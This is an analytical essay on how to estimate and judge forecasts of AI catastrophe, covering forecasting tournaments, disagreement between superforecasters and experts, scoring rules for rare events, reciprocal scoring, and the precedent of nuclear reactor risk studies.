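The geometric mean is more useful for combining several people's estimates of the same thing. If three forecasters say 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, 1% is a sensible middle estimate. The arithmetic mean, 3.7%, comes almost entirely from the highest answer. The critic therefore suggested using geometric means to combine experts' estimates of each step, then an arithmetic mean over the remaining uncertainty. The essay's survey was hard to classify because its simulated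 worlds came from mixing different people's answers. But anyone who treats them as worlds we might live in, each with its own risk, should bet using 9.65%.

Averaging each step separately can also produce the wrong total. Suppose two steps each have a 90% probability under a pessimistic model and 10% under an optimistic one, and both models deserve equal weight. Multiplying the steps within each model gives totals of 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging each step first gives 50% for both, and multiplying those gives only 25%. Someone who thinks AI systems may be generally easy or generally hard to control should therefore calculate the whole chain under each possibility before averaging.

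### Four months of argument

Numbers could also help people resolve a disagreement by showing them what to argue about. But in the 2022 tournament, four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, despite rewards for persuasive arguments. The AI experts ended with a median of 3% for extinction from AI, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range estimates. Seeing the numbers at least corrected their false impression of how widely others shared their view.

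Two other results suggest that the disagreement wasn't mainly about the near future of AI. Experts and superforecasters often made similar short-term forecasts about AI but gave very different chances of extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons. They may have a darker view of the world in general, or they may think AI will make the other dangers worse.

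Some readers thought that the participants hadn't argued enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that even a smart person might not absorb the case for AI risk in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. The institute ran a smaller, more intensive project to test this explanation.

### Twenty-two people look for a decisive question

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a project in which 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI worked together in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. For this project, an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in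 which fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was below $1 trillion a year.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They wrote explanations, argued on a forum and met in pairs every two weeks, where each person had to summarize the other's view. By the end, both groups could describe the other side's main arguments well, but the sceptics' median estimate had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the political response to AI after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model at the time, so the discussion itself may have had an even smaller effect.

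The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250. The group made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. For each event, participants estimated the chance that it would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The organisers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't. For example, if someone puts the overall risk at 20%, the chance of the event at 35% and the risk if it happens at 28%, then the risk if it doesn't happen must be 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

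The table gives the median answers to six questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk: if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
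| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
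| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average, a reduction of only about 5%.

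The sceptics' response looks larger as a ratio. If evaluators found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only from 0.1% to 1%. The gap in percentage points can't shrink much unless the concerned participants lower their estimates or the sceptics raise theirs enormously.

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%. So the lack of a decisive question doesn't prove that the sceptics were stubborn.

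Even when people disagree strongly, the answer to one question could still resolve most of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which the first person puts at 1% and the second at 44%. Once they learn whether the growth happened, they will agree almost completely about the risk.

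The alignment question in the table is almost the reverse. Both groups gave a theoretical solution a 5% chance by 2030, but a solution would cut the concerned group's estimate to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged. The groups therefore disagree about how much a solution would matter, not how likely it is. Research on that question could reassure the concerned group without giving either side evidence that the other had been right.

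For both groups, the most informative question before 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would raise their estimate if superforecasters became more worried, but would not change it if alignment researchers became less worried. Following a trusted group is reasonable if its members have learned something new, although several people could count the same evidence more than once. But knowing whom they would follow doesn't tell either side what that new evidence would be.

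Interviews may produce better questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 experts and three skilled forecasters which events would change their estimates, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then rated a selection of these alongside popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, they rated those from the interviews nine times as informative, on average, as the popular ones.

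The most informative question in that study was about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response. It was only 6.3% as informative as learning whether AI would cause extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best website question. These scores depend on how much people predicted they would change their minds, and nobody yet knows whether they will.

Such predictions can be unstable. The 22 participants spent ten minutes considering how the risk would change if AI killed increasing numbers of people in two separate events. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. In the longer exercise, the figures were 17% and 23%. The organisers had made the question more precise, which may explain part of the change. The same event could also be evidence of greater danger or of a stronger response to come, because deaths can make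 governments act.

### Source or size?

The groups' other forecasts help explain why their estimates of catastrophe, 20% and 0.12%, differ so much. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. If a catastrophe requires AI that powerful, the chance of catastrophe once it exists is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. The ratio between these estimates is about the same as between the original ones, so almost all of the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

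Part of the disagreement is about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a broader set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. Many sceptics therefore expected serious trouble from AI, but probably after 2100.

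The groups also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone, but this explains less of the gap between their forecasts than it might seem to. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which could leave billions alive, the sceptics raised their estimate to 1% and the concerned group gave 32%. Neither question covered a future in which AI takes control but lets most people live.

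Participants' written explanations show that the two groups started from different assumptions and trusted different kinds of argument, which the forecasts don't measure. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. The concerned group might therefore see Carlsmith's chain as strong evidence, while the sceptics might see it as a reason for doubt, even if they agreed about several of its steps.

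Better-informed argument doesn't always resolve a disagreement like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Many said they understood more precisely when each theory held. The 22 participants learned something similar, although much of it came from having to explain their numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests studying whether people who trust long theoretical arguments make more or less accurate forecasts. That would give both groups evidence about the habit of reasoning that divides them.

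## Whether skill at forecasting catastrophe can be measured

Track records would be a natural way to choose between an AI expert who puts extinction at 3% and a superforecaster who puts it at 0.38%, but there are three obstacles. Catastrophes are rare, so a forecaster can badly misjudge their probability for years without any outcome revealing the error. Forecasts for 2100 take decades to resolve, and nobody would be left to score them after an extinction. Skill at forecasting elections or oil prices may also not carry over to AI. Rarity is easier to overcome than critics suggest, and doubts about transfer are harder to answer, though critics often treat the obstacles as a single problem.

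### Two forecasters and a trillion questions

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that track records can't show who exaggerates rare risks. Two forecasters, F and G, forecast different sets of events. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, such as an event with a one-in-a-million chance. An observer would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to tell that F is better using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

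G's floor, ε, is 0.01. When an event's true probability p is below ε, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (ε − p)². Averaged over all values of p from 0 to ε, this gap is ε²/3, or about 0.000033. Only one event in a hundred has a p that low, so the average gap over all events is ε³/3, or about 0.00000033.

Random variation easily obscures such a small gap. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average over N events typically differs from its expected value by √(0.1/N). This error shrinks to the size of the gap, ε³/3, only when N reaches 0.1/(ε³/3)², or about 900 billion.

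Under the logarithmic score, G's expected loss on a rare event is p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)). The loss averages about ε/4 over the rare events and ε²/4, or 0.000025, over all events. The same calculation gives 0.1/0.000025², or 160 million forecasts.

With this many forecasts, the noise is still as large as the gap, so G would often come out ahead. Based on the exact variance of each score, the observer would need about two billion forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, and two trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of beating G. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are therefore too low, if anything, for the situation they describe. But that situation makes the observer's task much harder than it has to be.

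### Asking only about rare events

F and G forecast different events, so one of them may have had easier or luckier questions. If they instead forecast the same events, as people in tournaments usually do, their scores are identical on 99 questions out of 100 and the luck on those questions cancels out. The difference between their Brier scores on a single event then has a mean of ε³/3 and a variance of about ε⁴/3. For a 95% chance that F scores better, N has to be about 1.645² × 3/ε², or 81,000. Under the logarithmic score, the mean and the variance are both about ε²/4, and N is about 108,000.

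Only one in a hundred of those questions concerns an event with a probability below 1%, so most are still wasted. Organisers who ask only about such events need roughly 1,000 questions. That would be a large tournament, but the Good Judgment Project asked more than 400 questions in four years.

An observer can test whether G exaggerates without comparing G to F. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, about three should have happened, and the chance of none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. By the usual 5% standard, this is evidence that G's forecasts were too high. A few hundred well-chosen questions can therefore reveal overestimation in 1% forecasts, although Narayanan and Kapoor write that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

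The test is best at detecting large exaggerations. If the true chance of each event is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen and G will fail. G will fail 74% of the time if the true chance is 0.1%, and 22% of the time if it is 0.5%.

The number of questions grows in proportion as the stated probability falls, and is roughly three divided by that probability.

| Probability given to each event | Events needed, if none happens | The same figure in the 2022 tournament |
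|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | AI experts, extinction from AI by 2100 |
| 1% | 299 | |
| 0.38% | 787 | Superforecasters, extinction from AI by 2100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | |
| 0.0001% | About 3 million | Superforecasters, extinction from AI by 2030 |

A forecast of one in a million can't be tested because the event is too rare. Nobody can choose between 3% and 0.38% for a different reason, which is that there are no comparable events to check them against. About a hundred would go a long way towards settling the question.

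Underestimates take fewer questions to detect. If someone assigns a one-in-a-million probability to events that really have a 1% chance, one of them will probably happen within 70 questions, and that single occurrence would be very strong evidence against the forecasts.

The events also have to be independent. A forecaster might give each of 300 banks a 1% chance of failing this year. If a financial crisis comes one year in ten and brings down 30 of them at random, and no bank fails otherwise, 1% is right for every bank. Yet no bank fails in nine years out of ten, so one year without failures is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. AI disasters may also share a cause, such as a flaw in a model that thousands of companies use.

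Some statistical results seem to support a more pessimistic view. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) showed that proper scoring rules can't reliably distinguish forecasts that differ only in their tails. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens that result and concludes that proper scores are a poor way to rank forecasts by how well they describe extremes. These results concern forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of deaths in a disaster. Adding a one-in-a-billion chance of something vastly worse to a good forecast changes its tail completely but leaves its expected score almost the same.

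The 300-event test avoids this problem by fixing the threshold and the probability in advance. But it doesn't show whether someone can describe how bad the worst disasters could get, and for AI that matters as much as whether a disaster happens. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating forecasts of rare events can take large samples, even with a suitable score.

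Simulated worlds could supply such samples. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed using these worlds to let people practise judging probabilities below 1%. Researchers would still have to show that the skill works outside the simulation.

### Whether scoring rewards high estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring pushes forecasters to exaggerate. The logarithmic score infinitely penalizes a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens, but one who says 1% too often loses very little. They conclude that it is rational for a forecaster with a range of estimates to report the higher end.

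In the earlier example, a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. Reporting the average, 5.05%, gives an expected logarithmic score of 0.200, where lower is better. Reporting 10% gives 0.216, 1% gives 0.242, and 0.1% gives 0.350. The average is therefore the best report, but a forecaster who can't work it out and has to choose one end should choose the higher one. To that extent, Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

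One paper concedes in a footnote that proper scores reward reporting the average of the probabilities a forecaster considers possible, but suggests that the median might be closer to what people mean by a "true belief". A few high possibilities can pull the average above the median. The average is also the right number for placing a bet, so the score doesn't distort the forecast by rewarding it.

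Scoring systems can be worse in practice than in theory. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, used a version of the Brier score that wasn't proper, because it averaged each forecaster's score over the time a question stayed open. For example, a question might be set to stay open for a year, about an event that has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark and can't happen at any other time. If the event happens, the question closes and the first two weeks determine the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of the score.

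A forecaster who reports x in those two weeks, and 0% afterwards, therefore expects a score of 0.1 × (1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × x². This is lowest when x is 74%, even though the forecaster believes the chance is 10%. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, and could only happen on the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen say the best report is 99.86%, but their own formula gives about 88%. Both are far too high for a 1% risk. They note that a question about nuclear war, asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, could have had this fault.

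When a question resolves can distort forecasts even under a proper score. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster who expected many points if the US government sued a big technology company soon. The question would resolve "no" only five years later, when the forecaster probably wouldn't care. This timing encourages high estimates. Questions about extinction encourage low ones, because nobody can collect a prize afterward, and a forecaster who wanted only to win money would report 0%.

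Prizes for the top few places also distort forecasts, because a contestant may win by favoring an unexpected outcome that the others missed. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulations of a five-question tournament with 30 opponents, a perfect forecaster who reported honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. The same forecaster could raise this to 17.3% by misstating two answers.

Forecasters can also improve an average Brier score by choosing easy questions. Someone with an average of 0.09 can protect it by skipping every question with a true chance between 10% and 90%, because even if they know the chance exactly, their expected score on such a question is worse than 0.09. The simplest way to improve the average is to answer hundreds of questions about unlikely events. A forecaster who says 1% each time scores 0.0001 whenever nothing happens, and looks highly skilled even if every risk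 was one in a million. A good average is therefore weak evidence of skill with rare events unless readers know what the questions were.

### Where superforecasters earned their reputation

Superforecasters are the obvious people to ask about an unfamiliar risk, but the tournaments that identified them avoided very unlikely events. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the organisers chose questions that were neither hopeless nor trivial, about events that question writers judged in advance to have between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. Examples include the collapse of Bashar al-Assad's government in 2013 and clashes between navies in the South China Sea.

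On such questions, the programme that Tetlock and Mellers ran had average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors and an official control group. But Tetlock and colleagues expect the advantage to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and in 2022 they wrote that nobody had tested whether their selection and training methods could produce teams that handle tail risks. Their admission is more credible because they were defending superforecasting against the risk writer Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who had called the programme a "masquerade".

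Their illustration of forecasting skill shows why rare events are hard to forecast. At a threshold that catches half of the events that happen, a superforecaster raises a false alarm for about 16% of the events that don't, and an ordinary forecaster for 31%. If half of all the events happen, about three in four of the superforecaster's alarms are right. If the same skill carried over to events that happen once in a thousand cases, almost every alarm would be false, with only 1 in 320 right for the superforecaster and 1 in 620 for the ordinary forecaster.

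Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasting skill carries over to AI catastrophe at all. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe it because of that record. They think AI extinction is about as far from anything forecasters have practised on as an alien landing is. This is a matter of degree, as they acknowledge, because part of a forecast about AI catastrophe is a forecast about how quickly AI will improve, which researchers can check.

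### The first results from the 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament included short-range questions partly for this purpose. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. Four of these questions were about AI performance, three on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI) and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI did better on all four than most participants expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants gave these probabilities to what happened.

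| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level olympiad performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, superforecasters more so. On each question, the experts gave two to four times as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the evidence is much weaker, perhaps little stronger than a single question would provide.

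The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Their better AI forecasts may reflect a general belief in rapid progress as much as any special knowledge of AI.

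Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. That superforecasters matched specialists outside their own subjects is reasonable evidence that their forecasting skill transfers.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still didn't beat the trend rule. A rule that predicts no change will score well until the year of a catastrophe, so results on these questions are weak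 evidence of who would foresee one.

Accuracy on these questions showed no clear correlation with estimates of long-term risk. The two may be unrelated, but a score based on 38 questions depends a lot on luck, which would hide a modest relationship. The questions also covered energy and weapons, so it would be fairer to compare accuracy on the AI questions alone with estimates of AI risk. However, four questions whose answers depended on the same surprise would provide little evidence for such a comparison.

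More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

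### Forecasts of AI progress in 2026

Superforecasters showed the same caution in other contests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Their success in forecasting geopolitics did not carry over to AI benchmarks, at least at first.

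By 2026, superforecasters' estimates of AI's importance were moving closer to experts' higher estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The median forecaster in each group gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

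On one question, AI improved faster than the panel forecast while the survey was still open. The panel forecast the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so AI had covered about four fifths of the expected rise in less than three weeks.

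Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress up to October. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts, published in March 2025, also underestimated the pace of progress.

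This evidence favours people who expected fast progress, but it comes from one period in one field. After a long rise in the stock market, the investors who took the biggest risks look the wisest, though some were only reckless. Forecasts of AI progress likewise depend on one shared trend, so twenty correct forecasts are weaker evidence of skill than they would be if the forecasts were independent.

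Some forecasters expected AI to improve faster than it did. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), in which two of the scenario's writers checked their own predictions, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, more data had raised this estimate to about 75%. So progress over that period fell between the scenario's pace and what the superforecasters expected.

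The group's own dates moved several times in 2026.

| Published | What changed |
|---|---|
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August | The group's dates became slightly earlier |
| November | All the writers now expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |

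The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the April change, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), reports the August one. The November change was the most abrupt. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected the milestone soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR had estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Croxton (2026) also reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

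A good forecaster should revise when important evidence arrives, so these changes alone aren't a sign of poor skill. But a forecaster who uses evidence fully shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If someone's dates keep moving earlier, they were probably responding too slowly to evidence. The AI Futures Project made three revisions in a year, one of them tiny, which is too few to show that it responded too slowly.

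The revisions don't show that the new dates are right either, because they are changes of opinion rather than outcomes. The 2027 forecast at least has a deadline within about a year, but people may still disagree about how to score it. The milestone depends on whether a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. No company has to make that choice, so someone will have to judge what it would have chosen.

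Even a perfect record of predicting these dates would settle only part of the dispute about catastrophe. The sceptics in the 2023 project on disagreement thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but they put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12%. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, those who expected it decades later will have been badly wrong about timing, but they could still be right that people will keep control of it.

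### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring is meant to avoid the long wait for outcomes. Organisers split forecasters with good records into two separate groups, and each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast. The organisers can score a prediction about 2100 as soon as both groups have answered. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call this a "silver standard", to be used alongside real outcomes where those exist.

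The method relies on the idea that if everyone in the other group is careful and well informed, the best way to guess their answer is to work out the right answer yourself. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize if they all agree. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work. Any of these answers would win the prize, and once they had all settled on one, nobody would gain by changing alone.

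Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by assuming that Anna always does the work, that Bob and Charlie know at least one person will, and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie then have to do the work too. The last assumption is reasonable when the evidence is good, but it is doubtful for AI extinction, where superforecasters and experts still disagreed widely after four months of work.

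Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with known outcomes. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants made forecasts about Covid-19, the weather, share prices and other quantities for the end of that month. The researchers randomly told some participants that their forecasts would be scored against the real outcomes, using the Brier score, and others that theirs would be scored by closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win a prize only by lottery. The table shows results in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better.

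| Group | Median error of central estimates | Median error of full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People scored against superforecasters did clearly better than the control group. Their central estimates were about as accurate as those of people scored against outcomes, but their full ranges were somewhat worse. The two groups spent similar amounts of time on the task.

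The experiment is weaker evidence for long-range forecasts than it looks. The 17 superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on the real outcomes, which everyone would know a month later, so participants had good reason to expect the panel to be close to the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) makes a related objection, that the participants weren't predicting one another, which is what defines reciprocal scoring. For a question about 2100, both groups are predicting the forecasts of people who can't be scored on the outcome either.

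In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen strong forecasters to predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies or policy packages would affect US deaths from Covid-19. The teams' estimates converged, and the researchers think their recommendations hold up well in hindsight. The study showed that the method is practical, but it couldn't measure the method's accuracy because nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies the government didn't adopt.

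The method can fail when forecasters think the others are biased. In the researchers' model, each forecaster cares about both the truth and the prize, and reports a weighted average of their own best estimate and what they expect others to say. The two estimates are the same if everyone has equally good information and no reason to expect disagreement. But suppose an AI expert believes the risk is 10% and knows the other group will say about 1%. If the prize matters nine times as much to the expert as the truth, the expert's best report is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%.

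Asking for both numbers largely solves this problem. The tournament's participants gave their own forecasts and predicted other people's, so an expert could forecast 10% and predict that others would say 1%. But the second answer measures how well the expert understands other forecasters, and the 10% remains unscored.

Private information causes a similar difficulty. Someone who has read an important article in a little-known language may ignore it because the other group won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Sharing helps more with facts that people can look up than with an unusual argument that convinces one person but not their teammates. Friends in different groups could also agree on their answers in advance,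 but organisers can make this harder by keeping membership secret.

Agreement among forecasters can still help identify the skilled ones. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used people's answers to estimate who was most expert, without looking at past results, and gave those people more weight. This made combined forecasts more accurate across 14 datasets. However, all of those questions eventually had outcomes, and agreement is a good guide only if people tend to agree because they know something. If most of a group shares a mistake, the method will favour the people who make it.

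Predictions of other people's opinions are also easy to misread. In an early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress. Someone who answers 30% for "rapid" may be certain that progress will be moderate and that a minority will call it rapid, so the answer isn't a 30% probability of rapid progress. A commenter on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising its report after readers pointed out this error.

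Narayanan and Kapoor raise a further problem for any repeat of the 2022 tournament. Its medians are now public, so forecasters who want to match each other can start from 3% or 0.38% and adjust slightly. The two groups' answers might then move closer together even if no one has learned more about AI. To check for this, organisers could add questions with no published median and compare how closely the groups agree on the old and new questions.

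## Earlier estimates for accidents that had never happened

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of a disaster before anyone had seen one. In 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts about an accident that could kill 3,400 people, in which a reactor lost its cooling water and its safety systems also failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. The experts had made a single judgment about the whole disaster, as people do when they state a p(doom).

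Fifteen years later, the agency paid for a calculation instead. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed 60 people for three years to produce the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400. About 50 commercial reactors were then running in the United States, and in about 200 reactor-years none had suffered a core melt, in which the uranium fuel overheats and melts.

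### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team had no core melts to count, so they estimated the probability of one from smaller failures. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one of those systems to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Pumps and valves fail often enough that engineers can count the failures and use them to estimate the chance that a whole system fails, even if it never has.

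Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. The fuel will then melt unless emergency cooling starts, which needs electric power and at least one of two pumps. The power fails one time in 10,000, and each pump fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so emergency cooling fails about two times in 10,000. Multiplying this by the chance of a burst pipe gives about one core melt in 5 million reactor-years.

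Now suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a mechanic who sets both up wrongly. Both pumps then fail about 11 times in 10,000, and emergency cooling fails about 12 times. A core melt becomes six times as likely, although neither pump has become less reliable. Engineers call the failure of both pumps from one cause a common cause failure. Its probability is hard to estimate because counts of single-pump failures don't show how often one cause disables both.

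Rasmussen's team screened thousands of accident paths and added up the probabilities of the important ones. They estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1-in-200 chance each year once 100 reactors were running. They expected most melts to kill nobody. For all 100 reactors together, they put the chance of an accident that quickly killed at least 1,000 people at one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

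They conceded that they couldn't prove they had found every path. Their best reason for confidence was that a large amount of radioactivity could escape only if the fuel melted, and engineers knew what could melt it.

### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the commission with misgivings about the study, and the commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but couldn't tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. The study had ignored operators' ability to improvise, which pushed the estimate up, and had probably underrated failures with a common cause, which pushed it down. The reviewers were certain that the factor-of-five margin of error claimed by Rasmussen's team was too narrow, but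 couldn't say by how much. Lewis agreed in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

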